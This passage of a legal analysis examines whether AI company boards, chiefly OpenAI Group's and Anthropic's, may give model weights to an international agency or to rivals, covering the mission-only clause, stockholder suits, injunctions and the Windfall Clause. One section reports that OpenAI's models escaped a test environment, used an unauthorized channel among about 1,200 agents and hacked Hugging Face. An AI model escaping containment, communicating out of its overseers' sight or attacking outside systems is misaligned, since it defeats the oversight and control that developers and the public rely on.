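The Foundation could also share some technology itself, through its right to free use of OpenAI Group's models, staff and research. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation might use this right to help an international agency test OpenAI's models, but the condition about preserving the value of intellectual property would make it harder to pass on their weights.

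### The mission-only clause

Under OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which Fried and Reiter quote, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Directors who follow the clause satisfy their fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers are liable for complying with it.

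Directors of an ordinary PBC must give profit some weight, but Fried and Reiter suggest that weight could be as little as 20%, with 40% for each of the other two interests. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must give profit no weight at all.

Fried and Reiter think that investors have little protection with or without the clause, because a PBC's board is already free to rank profit below its other goals. Not For Private Gain considers the clause the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the clause adds little to the freedom of directors who want to share a model but restricts directors who want to refuse. An ordinary PBC's board could turn down a transfer because it would cost the stockholders too much, but OpenAI Group's board could not lawfully rely on that reason if the transfer were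 a safety and security issue.

A Delaware court might not enforce the clause in full, because a certificate normally cannot override a mandatory part of the statute, such as the balancing duty. OpenAI's drafters may have anticipated this problem. They began the clause by stating that the directors must consider only the mission "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", as if the company had done the balancing once, in advance. OpenAI can also rely on the charter exception in section 141(a).

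A stockholder would struggle to get a judge to strike down a term that two attorneys general had demanded and that investors could read before buying. The promise of no liability is less likely to protect a director who uses safety as a pretext, for example to help a competitor in which he owns shares. Such a director would not be following the clause, and a certificate cannot excuse disloyalty under Delaware law.

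### Whether the offer is a safety and security issue

Under the agreements with the attorneys general, safety and security issues include everything the Safety and Security Committee does and the board's decisions on the same matters. The committee reviews safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It can halt even a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", its contract giving the committee approval rights, or the 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

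The transfer in the example offer would very likely qualify, at least in part, because of the risks of misuse and theft. If the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model to the public, it would be odd for it to have no say over OpenAI sending the weights to someone else. Fried and Reiter also expect safety and security issues to arise in many AI projects.

The fee in version A looks more like an ordinary business matter. The clause applies to issues, not whole transactions, so the board could probably split the decision. It would consider only the mission when deciding whether the agency should have the weights, and then consider the stockholders too when negotiating the price.

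OpenAI Group's board would normally decide first how to classify the transfer. The committee could challenge that decision by taking up the matter itself, since the committee's own actions count as safety and security issues. But its known powers are mostly to stop things or require precautions, and none clearly allows it to order the company to give a model away. An attorney general could object if the board and the committee both treated a dangerous transfer as ordinary business, and a stockholder could object if they treated an ordinary business deal as a safety issue.

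| | If it is a safety and security issue | If it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the board considers | Only the mission | Stockholders' financial interests, other affected people and the mission |
| A loss to stockholders | Matters only if it would harm the mission | Matters in its own right |
| Safety and Security Committee | Has an effective right of approval | Has no special role |
| Refusal to protect the share price | Breaches the clause | Allowed if the board has balanced the interests |
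| Main protection for directors | The mission-only clause | The section 365(b) safe harbor |

Directors could still consider money indirectly when making a safety decision. They might argue that losing half of the company's value would leave OpenAI unable to pay for chips and safety research, and that humanity would suffer if a less careful company took the lead. This may be true, but it is also a convenient argument for a board that wants to protect its investors. The directors would have to explain why the mission depends on OpenAI, in particular, staying ahead.

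In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The new clause supports that director's view on safety and security issues. But the staff revolt that followed the dismissal shows that directors may be unable to sacrifice the company even when the law allows it.

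The clause could oblige the board to accept some versions of the offer. If the directors concluded that the rivals' commitments in version B would make humanity safer overall, they would have no permitted reason to refuse. The same would be true of version C, the free transfer to an agency, even if it cost the stockholders $500 billion. In practice, the board would have wide discretion in judging whether an offer made humanity safer. It could reasonably decide that the agency was likely to leak the weights, or that API access would do as much good with less risk.

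The clause would also help the directors answer a claim of waste, because a transfer that advances the only goal they may consider plainly has a corporate purpose. But the clause protects directors and officers from liability and does not state that a gift of the company's property is valid, so a stockholder might still ask a court to stop version C before the company transferred the weights.

Version D depends on who the competitor is. The case for it would be strongest if the competitor met the conditions of the 2018 promise. If the competitor were careless, the clause would require the board to refuse, even if the competitor offered a very high price.

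### The assessment of September 2026

Not For Private Gain reviewed each of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause. Its main evidence was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

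These facts suggest serious carelessness but do not show that the directors put profit ahead of the mission. Not For Private Gain left open whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs. It rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases. Kolter had testified in court that the committee formally requested delays twice and met no resistance when it used its authority.

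The assessment also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. Without such staff, if the example offer arrived, a handful of part-time directors would have to judge an agency's security or work out whether rivals could cheat on their commitments. They might depend on the company's own employees for the analysis.

OpenAI had already said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update its safety framework, and that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. Christiano's appointment on September 9 filled a seat that the assessment had criticized OpenAI for leaving empty. California's attorney general is also investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. None of these steps explains what OpenAI counts as a safety and security issue, or what it would do if a rival qualified for its help. Not For Private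 Gain asked OpenAI to cover both in its first annual report on the mission.

### The attorneys general and Musk's suit

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain explained in its 2025 statement that either attorney general could intervene if the Foundation kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

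California's agreement also requires senior managers of OpenAI Group to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to OpenAI Group's mission. The notice requirement does not list transfers of model weights, so the attorney general might learn about one at a routine meeting or after it had happened.

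It is hard to predict which side an attorney general would take. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Those aims could conflict, because a transfer that made the world safer might wipe out $130 billion of the Foundation's assets. Each of the two attorneys general is also elected by the voters of one state, who might not want their state to defend giving valuable American technology to an international agency.

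Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued to enforce its original purpose. Early in the suit, Delaware's attorney general warned that the parties were paying too little attention to the public's interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. When the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

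In May 2026 a jury ruled against Musk. The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the most realistic enforcers of OpenAI's mission, though it doesn't rule out that a donor could enforce a nonprofit's mission in another case. A member of the public who thought OpenAI should assist a safer rival would have an even weaker basis for a claim than Musk, who had donated to the nonprofit. The suit did produce useful information, including Kolter's testimony about the two delays.

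### Microsoft's rights in the technology

Microsoft used to have exclusive rights that could have blocked a transfer. Under the terms announced in April 2026 in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the loss of exclusivity as another revision of the partnership.

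The published terms do not appear to stop OpenAI from giving the same technology to someone else. The full contract may contain confidentiality rules or other restrictions, so the directors would need to check it. They would also need to consider the rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Weights that an agency uses only for research may not count as a product, but a new model that a competitor launched on its own cloud would risk a dispute.

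Microsoft would have a financial reason to object. OpenAI must pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. If a competitor used free weights to take OpenAI's customers, those payments and the value of Microsoft's 27% stake might fall. But a right to a share of revenue does not normally oblige the other party to earn any, so Microsoft would probably need a more specific contract term to stop the transfer.

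The licence also affects how much the stockholders would lose. Microsoft sells its own AI products, so OpenAI already shares its technology with a company that can compete with it. The stockholders would therefore lose less from giving a copy to a second competitor than from giving up a monopoly. A stockholder could reply that Microsoft paid for its access and that a free transfer would bring in nothing.

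Microsoft's rights would be a much bigger obstacle to a plan that put OpenAI's technology under the sole control of an international agency. Until the restructuring, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have kept such a system off the market for humanity's sake. The licence no longer has that exclusion. OpenAI can give the agency a copy of its models, but unless Microsoft agrees to give up its licence, OpenAI cannot promise that no one else will hold them before 2033.

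## Who can sue, and what a court can order

Even a transfer that clearly breaches the directors' duties will go ahead unless someone with the right to sue challenges it in time, and that person will nearly always be a stockholder. The attorneys general have a role at OpenAI only because a charity controls it.

### What a stockholder can read before suing

A stockholder who sues over a board decision must state specific facts in her complaint before the court lets her question the directors under oath. Section 220 of the DGCL lets her look for those facts in the company's records, even if she owns only one share. Her purpose must be reasonably related to her interest as a stockholder, and concern for humanity may not qualify. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let Charles Pillsbury inspect the records of Honeywell, a Delaware corporation, because he had bought shares to stop it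 from making bombs for the Vietnam War. A PBC's stockholder would have a better argument, since the public benefit is part of the company's purpose.

Cooley (2025) notes that Delaware courts had come to let stockholders see emails and texts, some of them many years old, if they showed a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) replaced this with a fixed list of records, including board minutes, the papers directors received and the questionnaires they filled in about their independence.

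For the example offer, these records would show which valuation the board saw and perhaps whether a director owned shares in the recipient. They would not include a private message in which a director admitted that the transfer would ruin the company. Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If the company kept no minutes, for instance, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A court can also order it to produce other specific records if the stockholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary.

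The company may also insist that everything it hands over counts as part of any later complaint. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the case can then read the minutes that help the directors as well as those that hurt them. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record how they considered each of the three interests they must balance, and those records would make up much of the evidence the board's opponents are allowed to see.

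The 2025 act probably matters less at AI companies than elsewhere, because their leaders so often explain their motives in public. The act also does not change ordinary discovery, so a stockholder whose case survives a motion to dismiss can still ask for the messages.

### Getting past the board

If a company gives away its model for too little, the company has lost the property, so a stockholder must normally bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Directors usually control a company's litigation, as Bafus, Bretan and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Endorses a New Three-Part Demand Futility Test*, so the stockholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Most stockholders do not ask, because by asking they concede that the directors are fit to consider the demand, and courts rarely overturn a refusal.

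The current test for futility comes from a dispute about Facebook. In 2016 its board approved a new share structure that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control of the company. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million defending the suit, and it paid the stockholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A union pension fund then sued to recover those costs from the directors, without first demanding that the board sue.

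In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the fund's suit and set three questions to ask about each director:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

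The stockholder can go ahead only if, for at least half of the directors, the answer to at least one question is yes (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2021, *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test*). On a board of nine, that means at least five directors.

Alleging carelessness alone will not get a shareholder past this stage. Directors protected by an exculpation clause face no substantial likelihood of liability for a lack of care, so they can still decide whether the company should sue (Holland & Knight, 2021). If a board today approved a transfer after two hours and without a valuation, as Trans Union's board did with its sale, a derivative suit that alleged nothing worse would probably end here.

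A director can also share a founder's ideals without depending on the founder. The court examined the independence of Facebook directors including Reed Hastings, who is now a director of Anthropic. The pension fund argued, among other things, that Hastings had publicly supported large donations by company founders. The court did not think the fund's allegations about him were enough to doubt his independence.

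The court looks at the directors in office when the stockholder sues, who may not be the ones who approved the transfer. If Anthropic's Trust and founders replaced the whole board after a bad transfer, a stockholder would find it very hard to show that the new directors could not judge the claim fairly. However, the new board could have the company sue the old directors, since the claim belongs to the company.

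A suit that survives dismissal can still take years, by which time a leading AI model would be obsolete. The board may appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to end the case. If that fails, the two sides exchange documents, question witnesses and usually settle. The pension fund in the Facebook case sued in 2018 and finally lost in 2021, without a trial.

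### Two percent or $2 million

Under section 367 of the current Delaware Code, only stockholders who individually or together own at least 2% of a PBC's outstanding shares may sue to enforce its balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the minimum shareholding only to derivative suits, while the current text also covers "any other type of action". A stockholder can therefore no longer avoid the minimum by claiming that the board's failure to balance interests harmed her personally.

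By listing its shares, Anthropic cut the stake that a plaintiff needs from 2% of the company to $2 million. At the listing price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake would therefore be worth $30 billion, or about 360 million shares, which is 15,000 times the $2 million limit.

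The $2 million test uses the shares' market value on the day of the suit. If news of a transfer halved the share price to $41.50, a plaintiff would need about 48,200 shares. Almost any large pension fund could meet the test. In principle, 48,200 people with one share each could also meet it together.

Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty, even if a transfer endangers them. A safety charity could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue as an investor, but it would have to buy the stock before the transfer, because Section 327 of the DGCL requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the transaction.

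Section 367 covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty. A stockholder with ten shares could try to avoid it by alleging waste or self-dealing instead. The company would reply that this was still a balancing claim, and no Delaware court appears to have settled how to tell the two apart.

### The higher threshold in Texas

Texas allows a much higher barrier. A 2025 law lets a listed Texas corporation use its charter or bylaws to set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing any derivative suit, including one alleging waste or self-dealing. Stockholders can't qualify by holding a set dollar amount of stock instead. Oreskovic reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, stockholders would need about $53 billion of stock to sue over a gift of the Grok models.

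| Company | Minimum holding for a suit | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Meta, Amazon | One share | The price of one share |
| Anthropic (balancing claims) | $2 million of stock | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group (balancing claims) | 2%, while it remains unlisted | $25 billion, if the company is worth $1.25 trillion |
| SpaceX (derivative suits) | Up to 3%, if its charter or bylaws set a minimum | Up to $53 billion |

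The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2% of OpenAI Group, but most of its other investors would have to combine their holdings to reach that threshold. If OpenAI listed its shares, its threshold would also fall to $2 million.

Texas also requires a written demand in every derivative case, even when asking the board would be pointless. The stockholder must usually wait 90 days for an answer, but can sue sooner if waiting would cause the company irreparable injury. A planned delivery of model weights would be a good example of such a case.

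### Why the directors would probably not pay

Section 102(b)(7) of the DGCL allows exculpation clauses, which protect careless directors from damages. These clauses cannot protect a director who was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. They also block only damages, so a court can still issue other orders against protected directors.

A judge applies the clause to each director separately. The Delaware Supreme Court repeated in the Facebook case that a stockholder seeking only damages must allege, against each protected director she sues, a claim the clause does not cover. If one of nine directors owned shares in the competitor that received the model, the case against that director might continue after the judge dismissed the claims against the other eight.

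Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, a Delaware charter may also shield senior officers from damages for breaching their duty of care, but not in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A chief executive who gave the board a careless estimate of the model's value could therefore be liable in a derivative suit even if the directors were not.

Claims of waste are more dangerous for directors, because knowingly approving waste is bad faith. They could get past both the exculpation clause and the demand requirement if the complaint alleged enough facts. Section 365(c) usually protects a PBC's unconflicted directors from damages for failing to balance competing interests. It also lets the company treat that failure as having been in good faith when deciding whether to cover their legal costs.

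Even a stockholder who won could not collect most of the loss. If a transfer cost $100 billion and each of nine directors had a fortune of $1 billion, their combined fortunes would cover only 9% of it. Insurance would add little, and policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

The recipient of the technology may be a better defendant than the directors. The 2025 act preserves claims against outsiders who knowingly helped directors breach their duties, and a large competitor could pay far more than they could. An international agency might lack the money, and it might not have to appear in court because treaties often give such bodies immunity.

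### Stopping a transfer before delivery

A stockholder with a serious case should try to stop the transfer before the company delivers the weights. To get a preliminary injunction, which would block the transfer until trial, she must show a reasonable probability of winning and a threat of harm that money could not repair. The court also weighs that harm against the harm the injunction would cause.

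Irreparable harm would be unusually easy to prove. In most business disputes a company can argue that damages will be enough to compensate for the harm if it turns out to be wrong, but here nobody could reliably value the lost exclusivity or collect that amount from the directors. The third part of the test is harder to predict, because if the directors had evidence that the transfer would prevent an imminent disaster, a judge might be very reluctant to delay it for a trial.

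A stockholder who brings a derivative claim, meaning one on the company's behalf, must first demand that the board sue or show that a demand would be futile. This rule applies even if she wants only an injunction, so evidence of mere carelessness may not be enough. It is easier to bring a claim that the company denied her a vote required by section 271 or its charter. That claim is her own, so she needs no demand, and it does not depend on how the directors balanced competing interests.

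The section 144 safe harbor can also block an injunction. In *Drakes Landing*, the suit over the rescue of MPower, Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the directors under section 144 if the PBC safe harbor had not already defeated it. But under the 2025 act, stockholders can still challenge a deal that was not approved as the DGCL or the company's charter or bylaws require.

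Section 365(c) does not prevent an injunction against PBC directors who fall outside the section 365(b) safe harbor. A judge could block a gift by a board that had never discussed what it would cost the stockholders, even if none of the directors would owe damages.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have a financial reason to seek this kind of order. The lawyers in the first Facebook case earned their $68 million by getting the company to drop its plan before trial, without winning damages. An AI company's directors might likewise withdraw a transfer once a judge had scheduled a hearing.

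All of this assumes that stockholders know about the transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could deliver in less than half an hour. US securities rules generally give a listed company four business days to report a major agreement, so it could sign the agreement, send the files and announce both afterwards. Having to get export licences or negotiate with several parties would slow the transfer and make a leak more likely.

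Once the recipient has the weights, a court can declare the gift void and order the recipient to delete them. It can appoint an expert to search the recipient's computers and fine anyone who disobeys. These orders may work well against a US competitor with a business to protect. But no order can ensure that every copy is gone. The recipient may also have used the model to train another one, and deleting the original files would leave the new model intact.

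### Suits over what investors were told

A stockholder who loses money because of a transfer might have a separate claim under federal securities law if the company misled investors. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a case about a Delaware merger, the US Supreme Court held that a breach of fiduciary duty is not securities fraud unless it involves deception or manipulation. If a company has said openly that it may give models away, doing so probably doesn't deceive anyone.

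In a derivative suit the directors pay the company, while in a securities suit the company usually pays people who bought its shares. Securities plaintiffs do not have to make a demand on the board first or hold a minimum stake. Exculpation does not protect the defendants in a securities suit, because it covers only duties under Delaware law.

Anthropic's potential liability to investors is large because it and its existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses caused by a materially false or incomplete registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If a transfer halved the price, buyers' losses could reach about $47 billion.

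They would first have to find something misleading. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the filing, including warnings about the company's governance. The company's promises are also vague. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think it has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, which would make it hard to prove a promise false.

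A buyer would have a much stronger case if the company sold the shares while negotiating the transfer and didn't disclose the negotiations. A fraud claim might also succeed if, after the sale, an executive assured investors that the company had no plans to share its weights and the company delivered them a week later, even if the transfer itself was lawful.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

Directors may worry more about the share price than about a lawsuit. Anthropic needs money to pay for computing, and it sold about 956 million new shares for $79.4 billion in the main part of its offering. At half the price, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. A transfer that frightened investors could therefore leave the company with less to spend on its next model, even if no one sued.

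Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Giving away a model would test the board more severely because, unlike a pause, it cannot be reversed when the company's finances deteriorate.

Investors who care about safety might support a well-designed transfer, but they had little influence over Anthropic even before the founders obtained their 50.1% of the votes. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company to pause its public offering until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The SOC Investment Group also urged caution and asked Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, for a delay. Anthropic went ahead, and buyers paid more than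 the $70 to $78 a share it had first suggested.

Employees probably have more influence than either group. Many own stock and would lose money if the company gave its technology away, and a competitor could offer them jobs the same week. In 2023, a staff revolt at OpenAI reversed a board decision within days, while a lawsuit might have taken years. Staff could also demand that their employer hand over its technology if they thought it was becoming dangerous, and directors might find that harder to resist than a letter from a pension fund.

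### The four versions ranked by risk

The table ranks the versions of the example offer from most to least likely to produce a successful suit. The ranking applies where the model supports a large part of the company's value, the board is independent and well prepared, and the PBC is listed. The ratings are judgments, since no court has decided a case like any of these versions.

| Version | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Most likely claim |
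| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D: free to one competitor | Very high | High | Waste or bad faith |
| C: free to an agency | High | Moderate | Waste |
| B: free to the agency, for rivals' commitments | Moderate | Low | Conflicts, or a failure to examine the commitments |
| A: sold to the agency for a fair fee | Low | Low | An unfair process, or a missing stockholder vote |

Version D is the most attractive case for a plaintiff's lawyer, because the competitor could be held liable if it knew the directors were breaching their duties, and it is rich enough to pay. A court could also order a US competitor to stop selling products built on the weights, which would limit the damage even if copies remained.

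An injunction matters more in version C, because a court may be unable to make the agency pay or give anything back. The risk is much lower for an older model, or for API access, which the company can end if a judge objects.

Version B has a stronger legal defense than Version C, but a lawsuit could delay it more easily. Several rivals would have to negotiate for months, and a stockholder who heard about the talks would have time to demand records and ask for a hearing. An injunction of even a few months could make the other companies withdraw their commitments. The parties could reduce that risk by exchanging API access first and delivering weights only after the court had ruled.

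Version A would probably attract a lawsuit too, since large deals often do. But if the board had negotiated a fair fee, a stockholder suing to block the deal would be asking a judge to stop the company from receiving that money.

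## Advance commitments and transfers ordered by government

A stockholder can more easily challenge a board's decision to give away technology already known to be worth billions. A company can weaken that challenge by committing to the transfer earlier, while the technology's value is uncertain and investors can still take the commitment into account. A government can go further and order the transfer, which leaves the directors much less to decide.

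### Writing the transfer into the charter

Every Delaware charter must state the company's purpose, and most say that the company may engage in any lawful business. A narrower clause limits the directors' choices. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, mentions companies that may invest only in real estate. Their directors must still try to make money for the stockholders, but only within that purpose.

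An AI company's charter could state that the company's purpose is to develop AI and give a named international agency a copy of each of its most capable models. Directors who delivered a model would then be carrying out that purpose. A clause that only permitted sharing would help much less, because the directors would still have a duty to use that power for the stockholders' benefit.

Laster describes two other routes. Section 102(b)(1) of the DGCL allows charter terms that limit the powers of the company and its directors, unless they are contrary to Delaware law. The charter exception in section 141(a) seems to let a company change directors' duties directly. Laster reasons that since the PBC statute lets directors balance stockholders' interests against other interests, an ordinary company's charter could probably do something similar. But he was explaining how a company could adopt the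 duty McRitchie wanted, and did not have to rule on an actual clause. A court might still reject a clause that required directors to ignore stockholders altogether.

Founders can include such a clause when they form the company. To add one later, the board must propose a charter amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. A later board can remove the clause by the same process, unless the charter sets a higher voting threshold.

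Converting to a public benefit corporation takes the same vote. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could approve the conversion alone, since he had majority control with only 13.6% of the equity at the time of *McRitchie*. But if a founder pushed the conversion through a week before a large gift, stockholders would challenge the two steps together. Converting years earlier, for reasons unconnected to any particular transfer, would be much safer.

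### Promises not to sue

A majority vote cannot validate a gift, but individual stockholders can promise in advance not to sue over a transaction. The leading case involved Fugue, a cloud-security start-up that ran short of money in 2021. Its venture capital investors had put in almost $39 million and did not want to invest more. A new investor, George Rich, agreed to lead a rescue financing if the venture funds promised to support any later sale that met eight criteria and not to sue over it, even for breach of fiduciary duty. The company was sold within a year for $120 million, and the funds sued.

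In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, Laster (2023) upheld investors' promise not to sue for breach of fiduciary duty, because it covered one specific kind of transaction and the investors were sophisticated and had received something in return. But he let the suit continue, because the promise could not protect directors who intentionally harmed the other stockholders. He also warned that a general waiver of fiduciary claims would be a "non-starter", and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable for retail investors.

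An unlisted AI company could ask its large investors for a similar promise. The promise would have to define the recipient, the technology and the event that triggers the transfer. A listed company could not realistically get one from millions of stockholders, and any who had not signed could still sue.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) contains the most developed proposal for an advance commitment. It suggests that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that colleagues at Oxford had liked the idea for some time but had done little with it because they were unsure whether directors' duties allowed it.

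The donation depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in that bracket to donate |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

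In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488.12 billion. A company that makes $30 billion a year today would owe nothing, because the threshold, 0.1% of gross world product, is more than $100 billion.

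O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that directors may lawfully sign because courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the company would get better relations with its staff, customers and governments long before it had to pay anything.

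The estimate is a little low because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method for a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion. A large company could still afford that, but the result depends much more on how far away the windfall is and how likely it is. If the windfall were five years away and had a 10% chance of happening, the proposal's own method would give an expected cost of about $288 billion.

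O'Keefe and colleagues recognized this problem, calling the project time-sensitive and accepting that signing might breach the directors' duties if a windfall were imminent. Directors of a leading AI company would therefore find the clause harder to justify in 2026 than in 2020, though they could point out that the donation would be a limited share of profits. In the 2060 example, that share is 9.8%, just below the 10% tax ceiling that Delaware courts use as a guide for corporate gifts. The share would exceed 10% once profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product.

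The proposal also compares the clause to stock options, which are cheap to grant but can become very valuable. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The comparison shows why courts should not judge a promise by its eventual cost. But Facebook granted the options to pay and motivate its chief executive. A charity might give the company nothing comparable, so the directors would have to justify the clause by less direct benefits.

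### Objections to the clause

The company might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary. The contract can prevent this by covering the whole corporate group. The company could also sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would still owe a donation.

The charity might also have trouble enforcing the promise. They argue that US courts would treat it as binding, particularly if the charity had taken on duties in return or relied on the promise. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is less optimistic about English law, warning that damages would probably not compensate the recipient adequately and that English courts read duties of good faith narrowly. It is also mildly concerned that many developers publicly encouraging one another to sign could breach competition law. An unlawful arrangement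 would be void, and the companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Rivals exchanging commitments in version B of the example offer would need to take this risk more seriously, because they would be openly agreeing to limit how they compete.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers by giving them more power than they would have under ordinary corporate governance. The proposal partly supports this objection, since it suggests persuading companies to sign by letting them influence how the money is spent. Independent trustees would reduce the problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats the clause more favorably, as a possible way to make competition between developers safer.

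### Promising technology instead of money

Under the Windfall Clause, a company shares profits but keeps control of its AI. A company that promises to hand over technology shares some of that control, which changes the legal argument in several ways.

The cost of giving a model away does not depend on the company's success in the way that payments under the Windfall Clause do. A signatory to the clause always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns. In the earlier example of lost exclusivity, a company whose profits were far below a windfall lost $20 billion of its $30 billion annual profit by giving its model to a competitor.

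If the transfer would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the promise has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is within the $3 billion tax ceiling in the earlier example. But the transfer may be much more likely, and at a 30% chance the expected cost is $30 billion. Directors would need a trigger that was unlikely and easy to verify. "When two named laboratories find that it can do the following tasks" would be easier to apply than "when the model becomes dangerous," which would invite a dispute.

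Evasion is also harder to prevent when a company has promised to transfer its technology than when it has promised a windfall payment. If a company sells its AI to avoid a windfall payment, a share of the sale price can go to charity, but a similar share would be of little use to an agency that needs the weights for testing. A contract to transfer technology would therefore have to cover successor models, exclusive licences and any company that takes over the research team.

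The safest form of advance commitment would be an option that the agency pays for. The agency might pay $1 billion now for the right to receive the weights if the trigger occurs, and promise to protect them and report any flaws it finds. The company would then have made a sale at a price that reflected the low odds of the trigger occurring, and a stockholder could not fairly judge the sale by what the model turned out to be worth. An unpaid promise could also be lawful if its expected cost was small, but the directors would need to sign it long before the trigger looked likely, because a promise made the month before delivery is effectively a gift.

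### How far a board can bind its successors

Boards often bind their successors by contract. A company that signs a ten-year supply contract must honor it even if it replaces every director. Delaware courts have been more suspicious of contracts that decide who runs the company. The main recent case involves the investment bank Moelis & Company. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, it promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would get his consent before taking 18 kinds of action.

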